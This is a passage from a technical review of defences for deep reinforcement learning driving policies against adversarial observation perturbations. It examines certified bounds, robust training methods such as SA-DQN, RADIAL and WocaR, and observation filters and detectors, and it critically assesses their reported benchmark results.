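A second layer can spoil this match. Suppose that the first layer computes a score for braking and a score for keeping speed,

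$$h_1 = 0.7+2d-3v, \qquad h_2 = 6d,$$

and the second layer subtracts them. Both scores are well above zero near the true observation, so a ReLU leaves them alone and the network still computes $M = 0.7-4d-3v$. But $h_1$ now has an interval of $1.9\pm5\varepsilon$ and $h_2$ one of $1.8\pm6\varepsilon$, which gives $0.1\pm11\varepsilon$ for the difference. The certificate ends at ε ≈ 0.009, or 1.8 metres, although no attack works below 2.9 metres. The interval method has combined the lowest $h_1$, which requires a short gap, with the highest $h_2$, which requires a long one. No single false reading can do both.

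The resulting interval is about 1.6 times too wide. If each of five successive layers widened the interval by the same factor, the final interval would be nearly ten times too wide. Tighter relaxations avoid some of this excess width by expressing each unit in terms of the original inputs, so that the opposing effects of $d$ cancel. They recover the exact answer in the example, but they have to approximate once a perturbation can switch a ReLU on or off.

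According to Zhang and colleagues, bounding a network's outputs with plain intervals takes about twice as much computation as running the network, but training with these bounds is often unstable because they are so loose. They used a combined method that is a few times slower than running the network and gives considerably tighter bounds. The methods that give the tightest bounds can be orders of magnitude slower. Bounds are easier to compute for policies whose input is a short list of numbers, because their networks are small. The PPO policies in these experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units each.

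### What the penalty achieved in 2020

The table shows average episode rewards for PPO on three simulated robots, first without an attack and then under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | ε | Ordinary PPO | Penalty by search | Penalty by relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
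| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The penalty helped on every robot and did little or no harm to ordinary performance. Policies trained with the search did better under attack than those trained with the relaxation, although only the relaxation offers a guarantee. The relaxation may have done worse because its loose upper limit penalised policies for changes that no perturbation could cause. However, none of the five attacks was trained to plan ahead, and later attacks that used learning were much stronger on such robots.

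On Atari games, training with the relaxation worked better than training with the search. With a perturbation budget of 1/255 per pixel, which is one intensity level in an 8-bit image, the search-trained DQN policy for RoadRunner scored 34,032 without an attack and 20,402 under PGD. The relaxation-trained policy scored about 44,700 in both cases.

The Pong results show that a policy can withstand attacks without being provably robust. The search-trained policy kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but the relaxation could not certify any of its actions. The relaxation did certify every action of the policy trained with it. Training on the bound therefore also makes the bound tighter, so anyone who wants certificates should probably train with the method that will later compute them.

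### A loss built on the bounds

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, make the penalty depend on how much a wrong choice would cost. Their method, RADIAL, minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For DQN, with $a$ the action taken and $y$ each alternative, the adversarial loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y D_y\,\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_y\big)\Big],\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

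The bars mark the highest and lowest values that interval propagation allows within the budget. The loss is zero if the two actions' intervals are separated by at least half of the normal difference in the actions' values. Otherwise, it grows with the intervals' overlap and is scaled by that difference.

If $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the braking example are the two Q-values, their intervals at ε = 0.01 run from 1.85 to 1.95 and from 1.74 to 1.86, so they overlap by 0.01. Without perturbation, braking is better by only 0.1, and the loss is $0.1\times(0.01+0.05)=0.006$. If braking were better by 1, the same overlap would give a loss of 0.51. Training therefore puts little weight on near-ties and more on decisions where the wrong action is much worse.

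Continuous actions have no list of alternatives whose intervals could overlap, so for PPO, RADIAL calculates the lowest probability that a perturbation could give an action that turned out well, and the highest it could give one that turned out badly. It then trains the policy on these pessimistic probabilities.

The next table comes from Oikarinen and colleagues' Atari tests. SA-DQN is DQN with the state-adversarial penalty. Both protected policies were trained against perturbations of up to 1/255. The attack columns give the average score under PGD.

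| Game | Policy | No attack | 1/255 | 5/255 | Actions certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 97.6% |
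| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.4% |

RADIAL matched or beat SA-DQN under attack in every game. It also trained faster, taking 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

The results on robots were more mixed. At a budget of 0.075, the Walker policy scored 4,475 when trained with RADIAL, 3,264 with the state-adversarial penalty and 1,283 with ordinary PPO. But HalfCheetah's ordinary policy outscored both protected ones at that budget and did not collapse until 0.15. The comparison is weak because these tests used only the maximal action difference attack, and other attacks can do more damage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, their relaxation-trained Walker policy scored 4,343 under that attack but 2,168 under the robust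 Sarsa attack.

### Estimating the worst-case return

All of these penalties treat each decision separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this is a problem with a walker who can take one of two routes home, one close to a bomb and the other well away from it. Both routes are safe without an attack, and a penalty may make the walker equally steady on both, but even a tiny deviation is fatal on the route near the bomb. A car that turns left through a narrow gap in traffic has the same problem, however stable its acceleration is.

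Their method, WocaR, learns an estimate of the return that would remain under the worst attack. Let $A_{adv}(s')$ be the set of actions that some perturbation within the budget could make the policy choose in the next state. The worst-case value satisfies

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{adv}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Suppose that entering the junction earns 0.8 now. In the next state, the attacker can cause either braking, with a worst-case value of 18, or accelerating, with a worst-case value of 2. Entering therefore has a worst-case value of $0.8+0.99\times2\approx2.8$. Waiting earns nothing now, but if it leads to a state where every possible action is worth at least 15, its worst-case value is at least $0.99\times15\approx14.9$. WocaR rewards the policy for choosing actions with high worst-case and ordinary values. It also keeps a stability penalty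 and strengthens it in states where the choice of action matters most.

WocaR uses a convex relaxation to compute the set of possible actions, so it needs no attacker and no extra driving to train one. The set may include actions that no perturbation can cause, which makes the exact solution of the equation a safe underestimate. However, a neural network learns the solution from samples and may overestimate or underestimate it, so the learned solution can guide training but does not prove a bound.

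Liang and colleagues report that on Walker, WocaR earned about 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than training against a learned PA-AD attacker, with about half the samples and half the time. The policy trained against PA-AD hopped on one leg, which they suspect was partly due to overfitting to that attacker, while the WocaR policy lowered its body.

This success may not extend to the algorithms that driving studies tend to use. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) applied WocaR's technique to off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience and include SAC and TD3. Training collapsed as the attack budget grew, even though the experimenters introduced the attack gradually and used tighter bounds than plain intervals.

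### The largest error instead of the average

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues that robustness need not reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues had shown that there may be no single policy that is best from every state under attack, which makes it hard to decide how strict a penalty should be. The 2024 paper assumes that a small perturbation does not change which action is best. Under this assumption, the best policy without an attack is also the best one under attack.

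That assumption is reasonable for an Atari image that changes by one brightness level. It fails in the earlier junction example, where a 5-metre shift can hide the difference between a safe turn and a crash. The assumption can hold when the road is empty or clearly blocked, but not in the close decisions that cause crashes.

If the best ordinary policy is already robust, the vulnerability of real policies must come from how they learn. Ordinary DQN training reduces the average *Bellman error*, the difference between the estimate $Q(s,a)$ and $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. If the error is zero on 999 observations and 5 on one, the average is 0.005, but an attacker will look for that one observation. The 2024 method, CAR-DQN, therefore aims to reduce the largest error.

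CAR-DQN minimises a substitute for the largest error over a continuous range of observations, because nobody can compute that error itself. The paper reports top-tier results across its benchmarks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to PPO, and that version would be more useful for a policy that outputs an acceleration.

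### What a certificate proves

For a policy with a small set of discrete actions, interval bounds can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the action chosen at a given observation. If this holds at every step of an episode, the attack cannot lower the return either, as in SA-DQN's Pong games with a budget of 1/255. But the proof covers only games with those starting conditions. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because training with bounds certifies nothing about unchecked observations.

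Proving anything about the return is much harder when some actions remain uncertain. If each of $n$ steps allows $m$ possible actions, a tester has to check $m^n$ sequences to find the worst one. For the left turn's 30 steps, two possible actions per step give more than a billion sequences. If the acceleration is continuous, there are infinitely many sequences, and the certificate bounds only how far the acceleration might shift at each step.

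To avoid a full search for the worst case, Oikarinen and colleagues assume that at every step the agent takes the action its policy rates lowest among those the bounds leave possible, and they add up the reward. On short stretches of Freeway, this *greedy worst-case reward* nearly always matched the result of a full search, though it was sometimes too high. For SA-DQN on RoadRunner, it was zero at a perturbation budget of 1/255, while a PGD attack with the same budget left a score of 44,300. The true worst case could be almost anywhere in between, because the attack may have been too weak or the bounds too loose.

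*Certified action selection* uses the bounds while the car is driving. Lütjens, Everett and How proposed it in 2020 and tested it on collision avoidance. As Oikarinen and colleagues describe it, the method leaves the trained Q-network alone and picks the action whose value has the highest certified lower bound:

$$a=\arg\max_a\ \underline{Q}(o',a),$$

where the bound covers every true observation within ε of the received one, $o'$. In the braking example, suppose that the reading is $d=0.33$, or 66 metres, with $v=-0.20$. The scores are 1.96 for braking and 1.98 for keeping speed, so an ordinary policy keeps its speed. With ε = 0.03, the lower bounds are 1.81 and 1.80, and the car brakes.

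The designer chooses ε, and the bound holds for any attack within it. However, the bound is on the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong. Liang and colleagues add that such bounds ignore what the attacker can do at later steps, so an action that looks safe now may lead to a vulnerable position. The method also needs a list of actions to compare, so it does not apply directly to continuous acceleration.

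*Randomised smoothing* can bound the return of a whole episode, because it does not trace anything through the network. The car adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of every observation, which partly hides the attacker's changes. Liang and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues with extending the technique from classifiers to policies. Suppose that the noisy policy reaches a certain return in a share $p$ of episodes without an attack. Under attack, it still reaches that return with a probability of at least

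$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ limits the combined Euclidean length of all perturbations in the episode. The budget therefore covers the whole episode instead of each entry.

In the left-turn example, a useful guarantee requires a lot of noise. An attacker who changes all 26 entries by 0.03 at five steps uses $B=0.03\sqrt{130}\approx0.34$. If σ is 0.2 and the noisy policy completes 99 per cent of unattacked turns, the bound guarantees 73 per cent under attack. If all 30 steps are attacked, it guarantees only 3 per cent. But if distances are divided by 200 metres, noise of 0.2 means typical errors of 40 metres. Hardly any policy would complete 99 per cent of its turns with such readings. With σ = 0.05, or 10 metres, the guarantee for five attacked steps is practically zero.

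### Stable actions and unsafe driving

None of these bounds shows whether an action is good. A policy that always accelerates would satisfy IGCARL's consistency constraint and be certified for every perturbation budget. In a milder case, the bounds certified every action of SA-DQN's Freeway policy, but without an attack it still scored about four points less than the ordinary policy.

Small shifts in the policy's output can also add up over several steps, even when a certificate limits each one. The car may then reach a state it would never have reached without the attack, where the policy would choose an unsafe action even from unperturbed input.

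In their left-turn study, Fan and colleagues found that a policy with stable outputs does not necessarily drive safely. They took five observations from a test episode, shifted each one along the gradient of the policy's action and at right angles to it, and measured how much the action changed. TD3 looked the most stable of the policies they compared with their own, which they attribute to its deterministic output.

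Under their planning attacker at ε = 0.03, TD3 completed 3.4 per cent of turns and crashed in 45 per cent. About half of the episodes ended with neither, and the average speed was only 8.2 m/s. At ε = 0.05, it completed 5.3 per cent of turns and crashed in 77 per cent. A stable response at a few observations had not protected the car from collisions or from getting stuck.

TD3 is an imperfect test case because it performed poorly even without an attack. It completed 74.4 per cent of turns according to the paper's results table, although the text gives a figure above 90 per cent.

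The two tests also used different perturbation budgets. The stability test apparently limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.1. Changing 26 entries by 0.03 each produces a length of about 0.15, and changing them by 0.05 produces about 0.25, so the attacker could reach observations that the stability test did not cover. The collapse shows that the local test was a bad guide to safety, but it does not show whether TD3 failed because small shifts accumulated or because its output was less stable farther from the original observation.

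A certificate covers only perturbations within its budget. In Pong, SA-DQN had a certificate for every action at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255. RADIAL had fewer certified actions at 1/255 but still played perfectly at 5/255. A per-pixel budget also doesn't cover changes to the whole scene. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary policies were more robust than SA-DQN and RADIAL to changes in brightness, contrast and rotation.

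## Filtering the observation before the policy acts on it

Adversarial and robust training both produce a new policy, which then needs a full round of driving tests. Putting a filter $g$ in front of a finished policy avoids retraining, which appeals to anyone who has bought a policy or spent months testing one. The same filter can serve several policies if they receive the same kind of observation.

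Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive what such a filter has to achieve. Let $g_1$ be the filter in place during training and $g_2$ the filter in place when the policy is in use. If the policy's output changes at most in proportion to its input, an attack can lower the return by no more than a constant times

$$\max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \lVert g_1(s)-g_2(\hat{s})\rVert.$$

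If the policy is already trained, $g_1$ does nothing, so $g_2$ has to recover the true observation from the false one. Alternatively, one can train the policy on the output of a coarse filter, which is almost the same for both observations. A coarse filter is much easier to build, but using one means retraining the policy, which removes most of the appeal of filtering.

### Noise and rounding

The simplest filter adds a small random number to every entry. In the braking example, a perturbation of 0.02 lowers braking's lead $M$ from 0.1 to −0.04, and the car keeps its speed. If the filter adds uniform noise of up to 0.02 to both readings, the car brakes in about 26 per cent of draws. The noise also causes an occasional wrong decision when nobody attacks. In this linear example, the car would brake less than half the time however large the noise, because the noisy readings still centre on the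 attacker's false values.

*Quantisation* rounds each entry to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. If the levels for distance are 10 metres apart, an attacker who shifts a reading from 61 to 63 metres has no effect, because both round to 60. But a shift from 64 to 66 metres changes the rounded value from 60 to 70, so the filter turns a 2-metre error into a 10-metre one. If the levels are $w$ apart and the attacker's budget ε is below $w/2$, the attacker cannot change an entry's rounded value in a share $1-2\varepsilon/w$ of cases. With ε = 0.01 and $w$ = 0.1, that share is 80 per cent. If the 26 entries of a left-turn observation are independent, all of them are safe only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

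Luu and colleagues tested rounding and *vector quantisation* on five simulated robots, training SAC policies on the filtered observations. Vector quantisation replaces the whole observation with the nearest of 100,000 to 500,000 typical ones. On Walker, rounding left the unattacked score at about 6,270 and raised the score under a PA-AD attack from 1,782 to 5,968. On Ant, vector quantisation raised the score under attack from −962 to 4,569, but the unattacked score fell from 6,859 to 4,785 because the filter discards so much information.

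The attacker in these tests knew the policy but not the filter. Across the five robots, rounding improved on ordinary SAC by 31 per cent, and vector quantisation improved on it by 55 per cent. When Luu and colleagues let the attacker take the filter into account, the improvements fell to 20 and 50 per cent. Even these figures may be too favourable, because a quantiser's output either stays the same or jumps, so it has no useful gradient and a gradient attack has to rely on a rough substitute. A search that needs no gradients might find stronger perturbations.

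### Averages over recent steps and the delay they cause

A moving average replaces the current observation with the mean of the last few. If an attacker perturbs one step in three, a three-step average reduces the perturbation to a third of its size but spreads it over three steps. Averaging does not weaken a perturbation that is the same at every step. A median is harder to shift with a few false readings. If the filter takes the median of the last five readings, an attacker who controls one or two of them can only move the result within the range of the true readings, and needs a third to move it outside that range.

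Both filters make the car react late. Suppose that an oncoming car approaches at a steady closing speed $v$, with a time $\Delta t$ between decisions. If the gap is now $d$, the last three gaps were $d$, $d+v\Delta t$ and $d+2v\Delta t$, and their mean is

$$d+v\Delta t,$$

which is the gap one step ago. At 15 m/s, the error is 1.5 metres with ten decisions a second and 15 metres with one. A five-step median lags by two steps, so its errors are 3 and 30 metres.

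For an approaching vehicle, the error always makes the gap look longer than it is, which is what an attacker would try to do. If the software divides distances by 200 metres, a 15-metre error becomes 0.075, which is more than the largest budget in Wei and colleagues' left-turn tests. This error occurs even without an attack.

The filter can avoid this lag by using the measured closing speed to update the older readings before averaging them. However, the attacker can falsify the speed as well. The correction also becomes inaccurate when the other driver brakes or accelerates, which is when a current reading matters most.

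### Projection and reconstruction

The numbers in a driving observation do not vary independently. In a queue, for example, the distances to the first and second cars ahead usually grow and shrink together. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the few directions in which normal observations vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $W$ and $\mu$ as the average observation, the filter computes

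$$g(o)=\mu+WW^{\top}(o-\mu),$$

and so discards everything that does not lie along them.

The PCA filter turns a perturbation δ into $WW^{\top}\delta$. If the attacker moves the two cars in the queue apart, the filter removes most of the change, but if the attacker moves both back by 5 metres, the change passes through. The filter may also partly remove real but rare events, such as a car cutting into the queue, because they break the usual pattern.

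An *autoencoder* is the nonlinear equivalent. Its encoder network turns the observation into an internal code, and its decoder network rebuilds the observation from that code. If the code is short, the autoencoder can reproduce only the patterns common in its training data. It can also learn to remove perturbations directly, if it is trained to output the true observation when given a perturbed one. Luu and colleagues trained autoencoders this way and added them to finished SAC policies. On Ant, the variational version, whose code includes some randomness, raised the score under PA-AD from −962 to 1,646, far less than vector quantisation did.

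### Three filters averaged on a simulated highway

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* combines noise, PCA and an autoencoder in highway-env. The researchers trained a DQN policy for 6,000 episodes without an adversary. It receives 25 numbers and chooses between five actions: change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At each step, all three filters process the same attacked observation, and the policy receives the average of their outputs:

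$$g(o')=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(g_{noise}(o')+g_{auto}(o')+g_{PCA}(o')\big).$$

The researchers fitted the autoencoder and PCA to clean observations, using 5,000 for the autoencoder. The table gives results over 100 episodes per setting.

| Attack and filter | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merge: reward | Merge: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
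| FGSM, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

On the highway, each filter alone halved the collision rate, and the average reduced it to 0.09. In the merge, the average almost restored the unattacked result. With 100 episodes, chance is unlikely to explain such large differences.

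However, the attack was easy to filter. At each step, FGSM used the gradient of the bare policy, $\pi(o)$, and none of the experiments used an attack that took the filters into account. Such an attack would not be difficult. An attacker could follow the gradient of $\pi(g(o))$ instead, since PCA and the autoencoder both have gradients and the attacker can average over several draws of the noise. The paper names PGD and black-box attacks as future work, but these would not test the filters properly either if they targeted only the bare policy.

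It is also unclear why the average works so much better than the individual filters. The paper suggests that each filter contributes a different ability, but it does not test any pairs of filters. Averaging helps if the filters' errors point in different directions. But the noise filter leaves the whole perturbation in place, so about a third of it would remain in the average even if the other two filters removed it completely.

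The autoencoder's code has 64 units, more than the 25 numbers in the observation, so it could pass on every detail, including a perturbation. Training on clean observations alone does not teach it to remove perturbations. The noise filter also clips each entry to the range 0 to 1. If the observation uses highway-env's usual scale from −1 to 1, this turns every negative entry into zero, including the relative position of any car behind.

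The highway rewards are also puzzling, because with a single filter the car avoided a collision in about three-quarters of its episodes but earned less than a quarter of its normal reward. It may have driven very slowly, or some episodes may have ended early for another reason.

Two omissions make the result hard to apply to another car. The paper does not state ε, so readers cannot convert the size of the attack into metres. It also gives no results for the filters without an attack. The paper attributes the remaining gap in reward, 18.38 against 30.63, to the continuing attack, but the filters themselves may cause part of it.

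### Filters that did more harm than the attacks

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a software library for comparing such filters and a benchmark of 192 combinations of policy, attack and filter. The benchmark covers six policies, trained with DQN, PPO and SAC in highway-env's highway-v0 scenario and in LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land. It tests each policy with four attack settings and eight filter settings, each including "none". The budgets ranged from 0 to 0.05.

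The score is the average return across the budgets, divided by the policy's return without an attack or a filter. A score of 1 means no return was lost on average. Scores can be negative because LunarLander gives negative rewards for failed landings.

| Filter | LunarLander: DQN, FGSM | LunarLander: SAC, PGD | Highway: DQN, FGSM | Highway: SAC, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.590 | 0.969 | 1.004 |
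| Three-step average | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.530 |
| Five-step median | 0.794 | 0.656 | 0.953 | 0.546 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.728 | 0.556 | 0.965 | 1.003 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 0.547 | 0.346 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.453 | −0.846 | 0.983 | 0.302 |
| Detector | −2.018 | −0.634 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that temporal smoothing consistently performs well, but their highway results contradict this. The three-step average was the best filter for SAC on LunarLander, where it recovered about 40 per cent of the loss. On the highway, the same filter reduced the SAC policy's return by almost half, although the attack alone had not reduced it at all.

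Delay is a likely cause. By default, a highway-env policy makes one decision a second, as in the slow case in the example above. A SAC policy in a continuous control setting chooses acceleration and steering directly, so it needs current readings to stay in its lane. The DQN policy only picks manoeuvres, which the simulator's controllers carry out, and this may be why smoothing barely affected it.

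Outlier clipping and the detector were the most harmful. Outlier clipping limits any reading more than four median absolute deviations from the recent median. If the car ahead has kept a steady distance, the recent readings hardly vary, so the first sign of real braking counts as an outlier. The detector replaces any observation it flags with the last one it accepted. As the car moves on, the true readings differ increasingly from that old observation, so the detector may keep rejecting them. These explanations follow from how the filters work, and the benchmark does not test them.

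Rounding probably did so badly on LunarLander because the levels were too far apart. Sixteen levels between −1 and 1 are 0.133 apart, so rounding alone can shift an entry by up to 0.067, more than the largest attack in the benchmark. Luu and colleagues had better results because their policies learned to act on rounded observations.

The highway results are weak evidence of protection, because the attacks hardly affected the policies. For continuous actions, the benchmark limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.05. Spread evenly over 25 entries, that is 0.01 each, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 in the left-turn tests. The highway PPO policy scored 1.000 with every attack and every filter, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on the observation. The benchmark also computes its attacks on the policy without a filter, and the filters process the observation afterwards. Since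 the attacks did so little to the highway SAC policy, its scores mainly show how much each filter worsens ordinary driving.

### Filtering only after an alarm

A filter that runs only when an observation looks wrong does less damage to clean observations. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for simulated robots. The method uses two autoencoders with memory to process the sequence of recent observations and leaves the policy unchanged.

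1. The finished policy controls the robot without an attack, and the researchers record its observations.
2. The first autoencoder, the *detector*, learns to reproduce these recordings. In use, it raises an alarm if any entry of its reconstruction differs from the received observation by more than a threshold.
3. The researchers apply two gradient attacks to the recordings and train the second autoencoder, the *denoiser*, to recover the originals. No robot has to move while under attack, which matters for a real machine that could fall over. An optional penalty also trains the denoiser to keep the policy's action stable.
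4. In use, the policy receives the observation unchanged unless the detector raises an alarm. It then receives the denoiser's output.

Xiong and colleagues tested TD3 and PPO policies on five robots. Without an attack, the detector classified at least 95 per cent of observations correctly, and the policies kept 91 to 100 per cent of their reward. Under attack, it missed at most about 4 per cent of the perturbed observations. The defence improved the reward in all 40 combinations of policy and attack, including those with two kinds of attack not used in training. The defended policies had a higher average reward under attack than policies from ATLA in six of ten cases.

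None of these attacks took the defence into account, so Xiong and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. It targets the policy and the denoiser as one network while trying to keep the detector's reconstruction close to the false observation to avoid an alarm. The table shows TD3 rewards under the maximal action difference attack. The figures in the last column are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

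| Robot | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Adaptive attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 390 | 2,219 | about 3,620 |
| Walker | 4,712 | 751 | 4,005 | about 4,770 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,935 | 1,770 | 8,946 | about 7,690 |
| Ant | 5,804 | 603 | 3,516 | about 2,530 |
| Humanoid | 5,438 | 431 | 4,849 | about 5,290 |

The largest loss was 28 per cent, for Ant. The defended policy still scored about four times as much as the undefended one.

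But the adaptive attack was not a strong test. In 23 of the 40 combinations, the policy earned more reward under it than under the ordinary attack, by up to 63 per cent. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. Xiong and colleagues say the search was difficult because the autoencoders are random and the attack had to mislead both the detector and the policy. The attack therefore missed more damaging perturbations that existed, and the 28 per cent is a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

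### Rebuilding the observation with a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise in small steps. During training, a program gradually buries clean examples in random noise $z$,

$$x_i=\sqrt{1-\beta_i}\,x_{i-1}+\sqrt{\beta_i}\,z,$$

where $\beta_i$ sets the amount of noise added at step $i$, and a network learns to reverse each step. An image generator of this kind starts from pure noise. As a filter, the model starts from the attacked observation and runs only the last few reverse steps, which move it towards something that resembles the clean examples.

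Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use this in their method DP-DQN, which they tested on Atari games. Pong shows why it works there. The game contains a white bar whose brightness is always 236 on a scale of 255. An attacker with a budget of 15 turns this into values between 221 and 251, which never occur in the real game, and the diffusion model removes the difference. The model generates four cleaned versions of the current frame. The car, or here the player, takes the action whose lowest $Q$ value across the four versions is highest:

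$$a=\arg\max_a\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a),$$

where $M$ is the set of cleaned versions. The $Q$ network is then trained further with this rule, so the complete method does involve retraining.

Under a PA-AD attack with a perturbation budget of 15/255, SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR lost almost every point in Pong, scoring between −19 and −21. DP-DQN scored 19.3 under the same attack and 19.9 without one. Most of its robustness came from the diffusion model that filters the observation. An ordinary DQN policy scored 18.8 with the diffusion model in front of it, while the cautious choice of action without the diffusion model scored −21.

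The filter was slow, however. On a desktop graphics card, DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames a second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A car at 15 m/s would travel 2.3 metres between DP-DQN's decisions. A faster version processed 93 frames a second and scored 18.2 under the same attack. Sun and Zheng say their method does not need to know the attack budget, but when they tested the faster version in Pong, they used different filter settings for different attacks and budgets. A defender who did not know which attack to expect could not choose the settings this way.

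This approach depends on false observations looking unnatural, and attacks that change the scene itself have since defeated diffusion filters. In a list of distances and speeds, a false gap of 60 metres looks as natural as a true gap of 50. Sun and Zheng noticed the same problem in a small grid world where the observation is the player's position, so they used a second method, BP-DQN, which relies on recent history.

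BP-DQN keeps a set of possible true positions. At each step, it computes where each could lead and keeps only the results within the attacker's budget of the new reading. Suppose the attacker can shift a distance reading by up to 10 metres, an oncoming car is closing at a known 15 m/s, and the policy makes one decision a second. If the first reading is 60 metres, the true distance is between 50 and 70. One second later, it must be between 35 and 55. If the attacker shows 60 again, only 50 to 55 remains possible. A third reading of 60 would contradict the history and expose the attack.

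An attacker who always adds 10 metres avoids this. For true distances of 50, 35 and 20 metres, the readings are 60, 45 and 30, which are consistent with each other, and the range of possible distances stays 20 metres wide. Past readings therefore help to detect sudden or erratic changes but not a constant error. The car can still protect itself by acting on the shortest possible distance, but it will then wait more often.

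Exact ranges are impractical for long observations, so BP-DQN uses a network with memory to generate 30 likely true positions. In the grid world, it scored 176 under a PGD attack at the larger of two budgets, compared with −53 for ordinary DQN. An ordinary policy with the history filter in front of it scored only 46, so the cautious choice of action and the retraining were essential here.

The diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) uses both history and diffusion, and works with an already trained policy. It learns from recordings of unperturbed behaviour, then estimates the current true observation and passes the estimate to the policy. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP has withstood random noise and attacks on the action and the $Q$ value in simulated tasks. But users have to set the number of diffusion steps by hand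 for each type and size of noise. DMBP also performs poorly without a true first observation, which a car would lack if it were attacked from the start of its journey.

### What to do after an alarm

Detection is only useful if the car has a safe response. The detect-and-denoise method replaces the suspicious observation and continues. *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, presents a method that stops the car instead. The PPO policy drives in highway-env and chooses from the same five actions as the DQN policy above. A detector adds a sixth, "failsafe" action. It examines the activity of the policy's two hidden layers, which differs between normal and attacked observations.

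The study compared eleven standard methods for finding outliers, each fitted to 500 samples of normal driving. It tested them on PGD attacks meant to make the policy brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. At the largest perturbation, eight methods separated normal and attacked samples almost perfectly. That perturbation was very large, with a Euclidean length of 3 on entries scaled from 0 to 1. If the observation covered five vehicles with four numbers each, this would be equivalent to changing every entry by about 0.67. The attacks were also not designed to avoid detection.

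With the detector in place, crash rates fell sharply. Pintor and colleagues set it to allow false alarms on 10 per cent of normal samples, and each alarm ended the episode, as if the car had pulled into the emergency lane. If false alarms are independent, a normal 40-step episode has a 1.5 per cent chance of finishing without an alarm. Random alarms at the same rate would also prevent many crashes, because they would soon stop almost every car. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recognising attacks.

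At ten decisions a second, an hour's drive contains 36,000 decisions, so a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. This may be tolerable if each alarm only replaces an observation with a good estimate, but not if it stops the car. Limiting unnecessary stops to one in 100 hours would require a false alarm rate of at most one in 3.6 million decisions. The 1,000 normal samples in Pintor and colleagues' test are far too few to confirm such a rate.

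Stopping can also be dangerous. A car turning left can wait at the line, but if it stops in the middle of the junction, it is in the path of oncoming traffic. Pulling over requires steering, and the car cannot steer safely using observations it has just rejected. It needs a second source of information, such as a separate radar with a simple braking controller. An attacker who only wants to block the road could also trigger the alarm to make the car stop.

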